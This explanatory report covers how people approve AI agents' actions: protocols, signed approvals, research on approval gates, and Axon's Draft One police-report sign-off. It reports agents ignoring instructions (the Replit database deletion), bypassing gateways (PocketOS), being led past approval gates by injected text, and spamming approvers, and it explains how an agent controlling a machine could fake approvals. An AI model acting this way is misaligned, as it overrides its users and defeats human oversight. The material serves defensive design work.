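An "accept" response is weak evidence of approval, because the server receives only a message from the application. A program under an attacker's control could send "accept" without showing anyone the form. The application must let users review their answers before sending them, but the server can't check that it did. Even an uncompromised application may make approval too easy. Applications that support default values should fill them in, so a box labelled "I have reviewed this report" could already be ticked when the form appears.

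MCP forbids servers from asking for passwords or payment credentials in a form. They must instead use URL mode, which sends the user to a web page outside the agent's application. A records system could use such a page to display the report and ask for a passkey. The application returns "accept" once the user agrees to open the link, so the server has to check separately whether they finished the steps on the page.

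The server also has to check who opened the link. An earlier version of the Model Context Protocol specification (2025) describes an attack in which one user, Alice, starts a request and tricks another user, Bob, into completing it. Alice's account then gains Bob's access. To prevent this, the server must make sure that the same user starts and completes the request. This rule works when an officer approves their own report. If a sergeant has to approve it, the department needs another route, such as a CIBA request to the sergeant.

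The Model Context Protocol changed in July 2026 so that a tool call no longer has to stay open while the user decides. Under *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server ends the call and returns its question, optionally with a block of saved data. The application gets the user's answer and sends the call again with the block unchanged. Because the block passes through the application, the server must assume an attacker may have altered it, and must protect it cryptographically if it affects what the call is allowed to do.

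The specification recommends that the block include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the call's main inputs. With the digest, an answer about report 4471 can't be used for report 4472. These measures don't prevent someone from using the same block twice, so the server has to keep its own record if an approval should work only once.

### Approvals that take longer

CIBA suits a person who can answer within minutes. Some approvals may take days because they depend on a manager, a risk assessment or a written justification. In June 2026, the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced that its AuthZEN group, which develops standards for authorization decisions, had approved two working group drafts for such cases.

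The first is the Access Request and Approval Profile (AARP). It builds on an existing arrangement in which one program applies an organisation's rules and another blocks or releases the action accordingly. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) adds a type of denial that lets the blocked program request access. McGuinness's blog post *authorization denied is no longer enough* describes the idea as "deny, but escalate".

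In the foundation's example, an agent tries to pay a vendor more than a set limit. The rules block the payment but state that it can be approved and what approval requires. The agent's program submits a request and receives a handle, a reference it can use to resume later. A manager approves the request through the company's usual process. The system then applies the rules again, and the payment goes ahead only if they now allow it.

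The second check matters because circumstances can change during the wait. If a sergeant approves a report on Monday and the officer loses access to the case on Tuesday, the system can still stop the agent from filing it on Wednesday. But an approver may say yes and later find that the agent never took the action.

The other draft, the AuthZEN Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization (COAZ), defines a common way to specify which authorization checks a tool call needs. One company's gateway could then apply the checks for another company's tool.

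Neither draft is a finished standard. The working group still plans to seek community review and developer feedback, and to test whether different companies' systems work together.

OAuth itself is also unsettled. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the OAuth working group spent a series of meetings in September examining whether its old assumptions still hold, partly because of agents. Flanagan cautions that a proposal doesn't become a standard just because the group discusses it. One recent individual draft, *AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance* (Gazitt, 2026), would let a login service query a separate rules program before issuing any token.

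### Where to put the gate

With the token-based methods above, the agent cannot file without approval even if it ignores its instructions, because its program has no token for filing until the officer approves, and the records system rejects calls without one. A developer could instead write "always get approval before filing" in the agent's instructions, but the agent might not comply. Jason Lemkin gave the Replit agent a similar instruction, and it deleted the database anyway.

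South recommends that services leave decisions about identity and permission to a dedicated authorization server, which here is the login service. A department can then change its rules in one place. The records system still has to check each token, because permissions have no effect on a service that doesn't check them.

It also helps if the token distinguishes the agent from the officer. *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), an individual draft from February, proposes that every token identify the agent, and also the user when the agent acts for one. The service must then use both identities when it decides whether to allow a call. A records system could therefore accept drafts from the agent but refuse to file them without approval.

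Some older records systems can't make these checks. A department could put a gateway program in front of such a system to inspect each of the agent's calls and hold the ones that need approval. A gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, and an agent may find another route, as the agent at PocketOS did. The records system should therefore refuse calls that bypass the gateway, and the agent should have no other credentials for that system.

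South warns that agents that operate a browser or desktop bypass the usual controls on calls between programs. If an agent clicks "File" in the officer's logged-in browser, it needs no new token. The records system would have to require a separate approval whenever anyone, including the officer, clicks that button.

Instructions are still useful for telling an agent how to request approval. Nick Davis, a vice president at the login company Okta, says in the OpenID Foundation's announcement that agents now respond to policy limits with increasingly complex workarounds. A proper way to request approval gives agents an alternative, but the service still has to block the workarounds.

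### Refusals, delays and repeated requests

In poll mode, the agent's program needs a different response to each of CIBA's main error codes:

| Error code | What has happened | What the program should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `authorization_pending` | The officer hasn't decided | Wait and ask again |
| `slow_down` | The officer hasn't decided, and the program is asking too often | Add at least five seconds to each wait |
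| `access_denied` | The officer refused | Stop and leave the report unfiled |
| `expired_token` | The request ran out of time | Leave the report unfiled, and make a new request if it is still needed |

In ping and push modes, the login service isn't required to notify the program when a request expires, so the program needs its own timer.

Two minutes may be enough at a shop counter, but an officer could be driving or interviewing a witness for an hour. The program can ask for a longer limit, but the login service may refuse, and the officer is more likely to forget the details during a longer wait. The program could instead simply save the draft and send the CIBA request when the officer is ready to review it.

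If the officer doesn't answer, the program has to make a new request to a sergeant, because each CIBA request identifies one user. The program should let the first request expire before doing this, or both people might approve the report.

After an officer refuses a request, the agent's program can send another, so an attacker could keep sending requests until the officer gets tired and accepts one. CIBA's optional defence is a user code, a secret that the officer must give the program before it can send a notice. The program must not store the code, so the officer has to supply it every time, which is impractical for an agent working in the background. The login service could instead block further requests about report 4471 until the officer reopens the matter.

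If the connection drops just after the records system files the report, the agent's program has no confirmation that the filing succeeded. Trying again could create a duplicate, unless the records system detects the repeated call and returns the original result. If the connection drops while the login service is sending the token, the program can't collect it again, because a CIBA identifier stops working after one successful use. The program then has to send the officer a second request.

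## How can an approval be tied to one person and one exact action?

An officer's approval of burglary report 4471 is worth relying on only if the agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that the system carries out. Kodathala and colleagues propose this two-part test, and they say that most approvals in use fail one part or the other.

### Codes that work for one payment

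European payment providers have had to tie approvals to exact actions for years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires them to check at least two kinds of authentication factor when a customer pays electronically. The check produces an authentication code, which the provider may accept only once. For remote payments, the regulation also requires dynamic linking. The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either makes the code invalid. Someone who intercepts the code for a €40 payment to a bookshop can't use it to send €4,000 somewhere else. According to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, the link to amount and payee comes from the EU's payment services directive, and the regulation sets out the details.

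The regulation also requires the factors to be independent, so that a breach of one doesn't make the others unreliable. If customers authenticate on a phone they also use for other things, the provider has to limit the damage from a compromised phone with measures that include a separate secure environment for the payment software. For a batch of payments, one code can cover the total amount and the named payees.

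Amount and payee are most of what matters in a bank transfer, but a police report can't be reduced to two facts. An approval code linked only to the report's number would still be valid after somebody rewrote the narrative, so the code has to be linked to the whole text.

### Signed purchases by agents

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies dynamic linking to AI agents that shop. Its standards work has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a purchase with the user present:

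1. The merchant signs a checkout, a record of the goods and the terms of sale.

2. The agent prepares two "mandates", one that authorises the purchase and one that authorises the payment. Both contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, a short value computed from its text, so they fit only that purchase.

3. A "trusted surface" displays the mandates to the user, authenticates the user (with a fingerprint, for example) and signs them.

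4. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and hashes before any money moves.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the trusted surface must be ordinary, predictable code with no language model, but the agent's provider may supply it. In one variant, the provider signs with its own key instead of the user signing with theirs. That signature shows that the provider vouches for the user's consent, so it is weaker evidence in a dispute with the provider.

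A user can also approve a purchase in advance, for example "buy these shoes when the price drops below $100", by signing a set of limits that includes the agent's public key. The agent then signs the final purchase. The merchant and the payment companies verify this standing permission by checking both signatures and comparing the purchase with the limits. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, notes that with advance consent, fraud teams and regulators still need to know what the user authorised and whether the agent stayed within it.

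When Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2, its checks rejected every attempt to use a mandate for something it didn't cover. They found weaker points in the steps around the signature. AP2's sample approval card shows a name that the merchant chooses, while the signature covers an identifier, so two payees can look the same to the user. A spending limit applies to the running total only if the developer's own software keeps that total.

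### Signing one police report

The same researchers built a gateway that binds approvals to any kind of tool call. The gateway is a program on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. To use it for the burglary report, a department would first have it put the agent's filing call into a standard form:

```json
{
  "action": "file_report",
  "approver": "officer-2187",
  "destination": "county-records",
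  "narrative": "The caller said she saw the man who left by the back door.",
  "report": "4471"
}
```

The standard form matters because two programs can write the same data with different spacing or field order, which would produce different hashes. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard, defines a single way to write the data. UCP, a shopping protocol that can carry AP2 mandates, requires the same standard. The gateway also rejects any field that the tool's definition doesn't list.

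The gateway stores this version of the call and computes its hash:

h = SHA-256(standard form of the call)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function that produces a 256-bit result however long the narrative is. The design relies on the assumption that nobody can find two texts with the same result. A full version of the call would also include the hash of each attachment, such as a photograph.

Next, the gateway builds the challenge that the officer's passkey will sign:

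c = SHA-256(standard form of {label, h, id, n, g})

The label marks the signature as an approval, id identifies this request, and n is a nonce, a random value that the gateway uses only once. The last item, g, is empty unless the officer is also granting a standing permission.

The gateway sends a web page directly to the officer's phone. The page displays the report and requests a signature on the challenge, c. The phone signs after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN check. The signature covers both c and the address of the website that requested it. The agent receives only the request's identifier.

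The gateway then checks that the signature matches the officer's public key, that it came from the gateway's own page, and that the phone verified its user. If all three checks pass, the gateway keeps the signature as a receipt and waits for the agent to repeat its request with the identifier. It then marks the approval as used and files the stored version. If the agent also sends a text that differs from the stored one, the gateway refuses the request and files nothing.

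If someone changes one word after the officer has approved, so that the caller "knew" the man instead of "saw" him, the changed call has a different hash, h′, which gives a different challenge, c′. The officer's signature is valid only for c, so the approval doesn't cover the new text. Correcting a comma has the same effect. Departments should ask for approval after all the editing is done, so that officers don't have to approve the same report several times.

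If the officer ticks "allow similar", the gateway builds a standing permission from the call on the screen and puts the permission's hash into the challenge as g. Recipients and accounts stay fixed, but amounts may vary up to a cap. The permission has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses.

This feature makes a careless approval more harmful. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that tried to apply a permission to a new recipient. With an attentive but imperfect approver, offering the permission cut the agent's success rate from 20% to zero, because the gateway detected the new recipient. With an approver who often didn't read the requests, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later uses.

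### What the signature proves

A passkey consists of a private key, which makes signatures, and a public key, which checks them. Years later, a defence lawyer with the officer's public key could check the signature on report 4471 but couldn't use that key to forge another. Some older methods rely on a secret shared by the device and the service. Anyone who can check an approval made that way can also fabricate one, so the department couldn't prove to an outsider that it hadn't fabricated the approval. A CIBA approval gives the agent's program a token rather than the officer's own signature on the details.

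Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them, to work out what follows from a valid signature. They proved that the officer's device signed the hash of this exact report for this exact request. This result assumes that the officer's account had no passkey from someone else. To conclude that the officer approved the report, one has to assume two more things:

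- the page displayed the same report that it asked the phone to sign
- the officer decided from the report and not from the agent's explanation of it

When the researchers removed any of these three assumptions from the model, Tamarin found an attack.

The page has to be assumed honest because phones don't display the challenge. The officer sees a request for a fingerprint, and the page controls everything else on the screen. A dishonest page could display one report and obtain a signature for another. The signature would still be mathematically valid and would match what the system filed.

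The signature is tied to one person only if the assumption about the account holds. The gateway accepts an officer's first passkey only with a one-time link that reaches the officer through a channel the agent doesn't control. A department could check the officer's identity card and hand over the link in person. If it emailed the link to an inbox the agent can read, the agent might register its own passkey, and every later signature made with it would verify under the officer's name.

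### What agent software does by default

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten runtimes, the software packages that developers use to run agents. They tested nine and reviewed the code of the tenth. They counted approval mechanisms instead of packages because one package has none and two others have two kinds each.

The researchers could measure binding, meaning whether an approval applied only to the action the approver had seen, in eight mechanisms. Three, including the one in OpenAI's Agents SDK, carried out only that action. A fourth did so unless someone could alter its stored data. In the other four, something other than the approver could change the action after the approval. Of the seven mechanisms that the researchers could test for a limit on the number of requests an agent could make, none had one. Based on the packages' documented functions, they concluded that none creates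 a signed approval record that an outsider could verify. The approval is typically an unsigned "true" or "false" in the program's saved state.

These are default settings, and a careful developer can add the missing parts. The audit also left out proprietary coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit did better in a separate test: it computed its hash over the whole action, accepted each approval only once, and didn't count a language model's opinion as a person's approval.

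### Building the approval card

Binding protects a decision after the officer has made it. It doesn't help if the officer approves the wrong thing, which an agent can cause if it writes its own approval card.

Kodathala and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent's call also sends a blind copy to another address, but its description doesn't mention the copy. An approver who reads only the description can't see the problem. A card for the burglary report could fail in the same way if the agent wrote "File report 4471" and the call also sent the report to a newspaper.

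The gateway therefore builds the card from the stored call. The card's title lists every recipient. The card shows each value as the system will use it, makes invisible characters visible, and separates labels the agent chose from the gateway's own. Two different actions never produce the same card. If the card includes the agent's explanation, it appears in a closed box with a warning that the agent wrote it and it may be false.

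These rules suit payments and emails better than long documents. The gateway shortens long values until the user expands them, but in a police report the long value is the important part. An officer would probably prefer to read a 900-word report on a desktop computer and confirm it on the phone. If the agent controls the desktop, though, it could display one narrative there while the phone signs another. A matching code on both screens wouldn't help, because the agent could display the right code beside the wrong text. The officer has to read the final version on a screen the agent can't alter, which may mean scrolling through it on the phone.

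### Fifteen AI models as approvers

Some products already let a language model approve an agent's actions. Kodathala and colleagues measured how much the source of the text matters by giving approval requests to 15 models from nine vendors. Of the requests, 23 were bad and 11 were harmless but looked a little suspicious. Each model judged every request from the agent's description, from a card with the agent's explanation attached, and from a card alone. Each model completed four rounds, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

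The models refused 30% of the bad requests when given only the agent's description and 98% when given the card with the explanation. The lowest refusal rate for any model with the card was 90%, and the highest with only the description was 52%. All 15 models approved the email with the blind copy when given only the description but refused it when given the card.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the card, but none when shown the description. Most of these refusals were caused by the test itself. The card displayed placeholder text that the researchers had used in place of real messages and files, and 88 of the 103 refusals objected to it. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders explain little of the improvement on bad requests, because the models would still have caught 92% if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as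 a miss. Even so, a card that displays more gives an approver more to object to, and unfamiliar formatting can look like a fault.

The study tested no people, only language models and simulated approvers whose error rates the researchers had assumed. The results therefore show what information an approver has available, but not how often an officer would notice a bad request. When the agent described an injected action as the one the user wanted, 54% of the attacks succeeded against a simulated approver who saw the agent's description, and 3% against one who compared the gateway's card with the task. The card didn't help a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. Showing that approver the card without the explanation cut the rate to 5%. The language models did about equally well with or without the explanation, so leaving it out seems safer until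 someone runs the test on people.

### Repeated requests

Even with binding and a good card, an agent can ask again after a refusal. In the simulations, an agent that could make up to 30 bad requests in a session always got one approved without request limits. The gateway's limits include one pending request per session, six calls per minute and a lockout after three refusals. With limits on, the agent still succeeded in 45% to 60% of sessions. These figures depend on the assumed error rate. For example, if an approver misses a bad request 20% of the time, an agent that gets three independent chances succeeds 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the time.

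Blocking further requests about report 4471 after a refusal would protect that report, but it wouldn't stop an agent that can invent a new request each time.

### Is a second device necessary?

In their experiments, Kodathala and colleagues also found that the phone added no measurable protection over a confirmation screen that trusted code built from the call and showed on the agent's own computer. The results were the same in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and simulated approver. In the other three, the difference came from standing permissions, which only the phone version offered.

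However, the experiments could not show a benefit of using a phone, because none of the simulated attacks tampered with the computer's display. A phone would matter if an agent took over the computer and could show a false approval screen or press the button itself.

Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, study that situation mathematically. The title stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning human approval that an agent can't take away or imitate. They assume that the agent fully controls the machine the person uses. This strong assumption doesn't fit an agent that runs on a remote server with no access to the officer's computer. They defend it by arguing that agents are becoming part of all kinds of computer systems and have escaped from restricted environments before. In their own tests, hostile text led agents running on several vendors' models to get past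 approval gates in existing products.

### Why no protocol works through a compromised machine

The theorem concerns a person, a machine under the agent's control, and a service that has to decide whether the person approved an action. Every message between the person and the service passes through the machine. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol in this arrangement can be both useful, meaning it accepts an approval when everyone behaves honestly, and secure, meaning it never accepts an approval for something the person didn't approve.

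The proof describes a machine that impersonates the person:

1. Take any protocol that accepts honest approvals. It specifies what the person does at each step, such as creating a password or confirming a request.

2. The agent runs a simulated person inside the machine. Whatever the machine would normally display to the real person, it gives to the simulated one, and it treats the simulated person's replies as real.

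3. The agent registers the simulated person with the service, requests an action, and has the simulated person answer "yes".

4. The service receives the same messages as in an honest session in which a real person approved. It accepts honest approvals, so it has to accept this one.

5. The real person never saw the request, so the protocol isn't secure.

More complicated steps don't help. The proof holds even for a person who can do any amount of cryptography in their head, because the simulated person can do it too. It assumes that the person and the service share no secret at the start, but in practice a password from before the takeover offers little protection, since the agent learns it as soon as the officer types it and can attach it to a different action.

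### What a trusted device has to do

The way out is to add something that the agent doesn't control. This is usually a device, but it could also be a place such as a bank branch, where people approve things face to face. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that an approval protocol can be secure if and only if the device has a protected connection on both sides:

- With the person, the device must be able to display something the agent can't read, or receive something from the person that the agent can't forge.
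- With the service, the device must be able to receive something the agent can't read, or send something the agent can't forge.

The person needs only a private screen to approve one exact action. Suppose a small device displays "File report 4471" and a random code it created for this action. The officer types the code into the compromised computer, which passes it back to the device, and the device signs the approval. The agent can read the code as the officer types it, but by then the officer has approved the report, and the code can't be used to approve any other. Codes from an ordinary authenticator app aren't tied to a specific action.

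A physical button is another option, but only with a screen that the agent can't control. Without one, the computer could display a harmless request while the device signs something else.

The service usually relies on attestation, a certificate from the manufacturer that shows that the device itself generated the key and whether anyone can copy the key out of it. Without attestation, the service can't distinguish the officer's device from one the agent has simulated.

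Breckenridge and colleagues rated existing methods against these requirements. They counted only protection that the service can verify, so a "no" below doesn't necessarily mean an attack is easy.

| Method | Displays the action on a screen the agent can't fake | Confirmation that software can't fake | Service can verify the key | Secure with an honest approver | Secure if the approver wants to delegate |
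| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code by text message or email | No | No | No | No | No |
| Code from an authenticator app | No | No | No | No | No |
| Push-approval app | Yes | Yes, if it requires a fingerprint or face scan | No | No | No |
| Security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Handheld reader with a bank card | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the bank that issued the card | Yes | No |
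| Dedicated device with its own screen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Countersign, the researchers' phone app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Security keys protect logins well but are poorly suited to approving specific actions. A login always means the same thing, so the person doesn't need to see what they are confirming. For an approval, they need to see which action they are approving, and a key without a screen relies on the computer to describe it.

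The push-approval rating is for Duo Mobile in its strictest configuration, which fails because the service gets no proof that the key is on the officer's phone. A police department could get good protection on Android phones if it trusts Duo to check that the key is there, display the request correctly and report the answer honestly, but it would have no proof to show a court.

In the card reader's main mode for transactions, the person types the details into the reader, which returns a code valid only for those details. Typing them in is practical for an amount and an account number, but not for a 900-word narrative.

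The dedicated devices are the Wultra Talisman, which banks and companies issue to their customers and staff, and Ledger hardware wallets, which people mostly buy to hold cryptocurrency. A Ledger qualifies only with an app written for the purpose, and the researchers wrote one because no existing Ledger app was suitable.

### Using an ordinary phone

A phone is the most practical choice for a police report, since officers already carry one and can scroll through a long text on it. Countersign generates its key in the phone's secure hardware. On Android, Google's certificate shows the service that the key can't leave the phone and that every signature requires a fingerprint or face scan. With each approval, the service also gets a fresh statement from Google that the app is genuine and the operating system unmodified. The app prevents other apps from drawing over the approval screen and signs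 the exact text it displays.

This still depends on the operating system to display the text accurately. Android's Protected Confirmation feature used secure hardware to draw and sign the text, but Google dropped it because few developers used it and it was costly to maintain. iPhones give the service no evidence that the operating system is intact, and Apple's certificate doesn't cover the fingerprint or face requirement. The iPhone version's rating therefore holds only if nobody has broken the phone's built-in protections. A Ledger avoids these problems because the agent can't run code on it, but the user needs a second device.

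By these standards, the phone page in Kodathala and colleagues' gateway would probably fall short, because the service can't verify what a phone's browser displays. Their design assumes that the phone is trustworthy, while Breckenridge and colleagues want the phone to supply proof. The assumption may be reasonable for a department that issues and manages its officers' phones, but less so if the agent can operate apps on the phone, as some agents now do.

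### When the approver wants to hand over the job

An officer with thirty reports to approve might prefer to let the agent approve them, and later blame the agent if one turned out to be false. This is a problem for most security designs, which rely on the user wanting to be protected. Breckenridge and colleagues call a method weak if it works only with an honest approver, and strong if it also works with one who tries to delegate.

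The methods differ in what the approver can give away. With a bank card reader, the officer could leave the card in a reader connected to the computer and tell the agent the PIN. With other devices, the officer could copy the key from a backup, register a second device for the agent, or turn off the fingerprint requirement. In all these cases, the service would receive valid approvals and couldn't tell that the agent had made them. A strong method therefore needs a key the owner can't copy and a confirmation requirement the owner can't turn off, and it must give the service evidence of both.

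Countersign is less convenient because its key has no backup, so an officer who loses the phone has to register a new one. Ordinary authenticator apps offer backups and text-message codes for this situation, but either would let the officer delegate approval. A department would need a registration desk open at night, or a second officer who can approve reports in the meantime.

Even a strong method assumes that the agent can't physically touch the device, so it doesn't cover an officer who builds a machine to press the button. The proofs also assume that the person using the device is its owner. An officer could hand the phone to a colleague, and only a fingerprint or face check at every approval would prevent that. The check would also have to reject anyone else whose fingerprint is stored on the phone. An officer who approves all thirty reports without opening them has also delegated the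 work, and no device can detect that. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest using strong approvals as evidence that an organisation has complied with laws on human oversight, but they specify that this is evidence of approval, not of "due attention".

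## How is an AI-drafted police report signed and submitted?

The program Draft One drafts police reports from body-camera audio. Its maker, Axon, is the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026). The officer signs by typing their name in a box, and has to copy or submit the text themselves. Draft One isn't an agent, because it doesn't file the report. But the officer's sign-off serves the same purpose as human approval of an agent's action, because text written by software takes effect in the officer's name.

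### From the recording to the draft

When an officer stops recording at a burglary, the camera's audio uploads to Axon Evidence, a storage service, and software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can ask for a draft. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes four steps:

1. The officer chooses one or more recordings. Draft One marks files with poor sound as not recommended. If the department allows it, the officer can skip the recordings and work from spoken or typed notes alone.

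2. The officer enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length between about 200 and 800 words.

3. Draft One analyses the transcript and suggests details to add, which the officer can type or dictate.

4. Draft One writes the narrative. The officer reads a preview and either inserts it into the report or discards it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that Draft One uses the words on the recording but doesn't process the video. If nobody at the burglary mentions the broken back door, it will be missing from the draft unless the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to say aloud what they see and to repeat what people tell them.

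Draft One may leave a bracketed note marked "INSERT" where the recording lacks a necessary detail. The officer can't submit the report while any of these notes remain. But EFF points out that an officer can quickly delete a note without adding anything, so a report with no notes left may still lack necessary details.

### The officer's signature

If the department keeps its reports in Axon Records, the company's own records system, the officer edits the narrative there, with the recording and transcript in a sidebar. When the officer submits the report, the system prompts them to review the narrative once more and type their name under an acknowledgement. In the default text, the officer acknowledges that Draft One generated the report, that they have reviewed it in detail and made any necessary edits, and that it is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events."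 They also agree to testify to its accuracy if needed. The report then goes to a supervisor.

If the department uses another company's records system, the officer edits the narrative in Axon Evidence, signs the same acknowledgement, and then copies the text into the other system. Draft One has no control over the text after that, so anyone with access, including the officer, can change it without signing the acknowledgement again.

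An officer can also copy part of a draft without signing. Draft One allows pieces of up to 250 characters, until the officer has copied half of the draft. From a 2,500-character draft, an officer could copy five full-length pieces, putting 1,250 characters of AI-written text in a police report with no acknowledgement. The limit probably exists so that officers can reuse a sentence or two without a formal signature, but it allows them to copy much more.

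Axon's guide has instructions for officers submitting a report for supervisor review but none for the supervisor. A sergeant who wasn't at the burglary can look for gaps and compare the narrative with the recording but can't confirm what the officer remembers, so the supervisor's review doesn't replace the officer's.

### Settings that a department can change

By default, Draft One won't write a report if the officer enters a felony charge or an arrest, but administrators can change this setting. They can also block whole categories of incidents, such as sexual offences or domestic disputes.

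The block depends on what the officer enters, so an officer who is refused can change "felony" to "misdemeanor" and try again. The software doesn't prevent this, but the log records both attempts, so a supervisor could discover it later.

Two optional settings are meant to make officers read the draft. One adds absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of trained squirrels, and blocks submission until the officer removes them. These sentences appear only after the officer inserts the draft, so reading the preview isn't enough. But an officer could find them by skimming, because they are much easier to spot than a wrong street name.

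The other setting requires the officer to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. A department can enforce this minimum or just display a warning. Moving words, deleting them or replacing a bracketed gap with new text all count towards the minimum, but removing an absurd sentence doesn't. An officer can therefore reach 10% by rearranging paragraphs without correcting anything. The setting also creates work for an officer whose draft was already accurate.

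Two other settings affect whether the officer can honestly sign the acknowledgement:

- When an administrator creates a new role, people in that role can't play recordings by default, although they can read transcripts and use Draft One. Unless the administrator changes this, an officer might sign a report without being able to check it against the audio.
- Officers can normally use only the recordings assigned to them. An administrator can open up colleagues' recordings as well, in which case an officer might sign a statement about "my recollection" of a call that they didn't attend.

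Other products may handle these steps differently. SmarterArticles reports that police in Heber City, Utah, tried Draft One alongside a rival called Code Four. Some tools rewrite a report that the officer has dictated, so the review is mainly a check on what the software changed. With Draft One, the software usually writes the first account, and the officer has to check all of it against memory and the recording.

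### Where multi-factor authentication comes in

Officers go through MFA when they log in, not when they sign a report. The main rule is the FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024), which covers systems that process, store or transmit criminal justice information, such as criminal history records. It requires MFA for both ordinary and administrator accounts. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the requirement dates from 1 October 2024.

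Under the policy, users must authenticate again at least every 12 hours and after 30 minutes without activity. If the session hasn't expired, a password or a fingerprint is enough. An officer who keeps working can therefore log in once with MFA and sign every report in a 12-hour shift without another check.

A separate rule lists other occasions when users must authenticate again, including a change in their role or credentials, a change in the system's security category, and the use of "privileged functions". Signing a report isn't on the list, and it isn't a privileged function, because the policy uses "privileged" for security-related work that ordinary users may not do. OpenFox, which sells software to police, says that only the policy's top-priority rules are enforceable before the end of September 2027. Those include the MFA requirement and the 12-hour limit, but not the separate rule.

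The policy follows the numbering of NIST's catalogue of security controls but omits AU-10, the control for non-repudiation. AU-10 requires evidence strong enough that a person can't plausibly deny having taken an action, such as signing a document. The omission fits the policy's purpose, which is to protect information from unauthorised access and changes, not to prove who vouched for a report.

The FBI released version 6.1 of the policy in June 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin* (2026) lists the changes, and none adds a requirement to authenticate when signing. Most of the changes to the authentication rules are corrections, such as limiting two equipment requirements to federal agencies. The Texas Department of Public Safety highlights MFA "across all CJI access points" in the new version, but that also concerns access, not signing.

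No rule or product appears to require fresh authentication when an officer signs an AI-drafted report. Axon's guide describes only the typed name, and the California and Utah laws on these reports don't mention MFA. A department could add the requirement itself, since the FBI's policy allows extra authentication within an application or for particular kinds of access.

The typed name does little to prove identity, because a name isn't a secret. A colleague at the officer's unlocked computer could type it and submit the report, and so could an AI agent that can operate the officer's browser. The acknowledgement therefore fails the first part of the test from Kodathala and colleagues, which requires an approval that a compromised agent can't give.

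Officers can submit Draft One reports only from Axon's desktop application, not from its mobile app. A larger screen probably makes a long narrative easier to review. But a department that wanted officers to approve the final text on a separate phone would have to build that step itself.

Under the FBI's MFA policy, if an officer logs in with a phone, unlocking the phone doesn't count as a factor, because the officer may have unlocked it for some other reason. The officer has to enter a PIN or present a fingerprint for the login itself. A department could usefully apply the same rule to each signature.

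### Deleted drafts and limited logs

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation of Draft One based on Axon's manuals and public records from dozens of police agencies. It found that the program kept neither the AI's original draft nor any edited version once an officer had pasted the text into another system and closed the window. If the report contained a false statement, no record showed whether the AI or the officer had introduced it.

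The logs recorded when an officer requested a draft and when they signed the acknowledgement, but not what they changed in between. Some departments couldn't find their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025, because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for the words "Draft One".

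EFF also reported that Axon had told police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that on at least three occasions let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

An Axon product manager had already said at a recorded roundtable that the company didn't keep drafts "by design", because it didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every draft. Axon hadn't answered EFF's request for further clarification when the investigation came out.

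The word-processor comparison is weak because officers write their own drafts in a word processor, whereas Draft One writes the first version and the officer is supposed to check it. Comparing that first version with the final report shows which mistakes the officer corrected and which sentences the officer added. It doesn't show whether the officer read the unchanged sentences, because a careful officer would also leave accurate sentences alone.

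EFF may have overstated its finding that there appeared to be no way to export a list of all the officers who had used Draft One. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025), dated two months before the investigation, lists a usage report for Axon Evidence among its new features. EFF may have relied on an older manual. The usage report doesn't affect the more serious finding about deleted drafts.

### What California requires

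California was considering a law on AI-drafted police reports when EFF published its findings, and EFF argued that Draft One couldn't comply with it. The governor approved the bill on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). It added section 13663 to the California Penal Code, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 and has five main requirements for reports that AI wrote in whole or in part:

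- **Disclosure.** The report must name every AI program used and prominently state "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." This can appear on each page or within the body of the text.
- **Signature.** The officer who prepared the report must sign it, on paper or electronically, to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true and correct.
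- **First draft.** The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- **Audit trail.** For the same period, the agency must keep a record of who used AI to create the report and which video and audio footage, if any, went into it.
- **Status of drafts.** Only the official report, meaning the final version that the officer signed, counts as the officer's statement. An AI-assisted draft doesn't.

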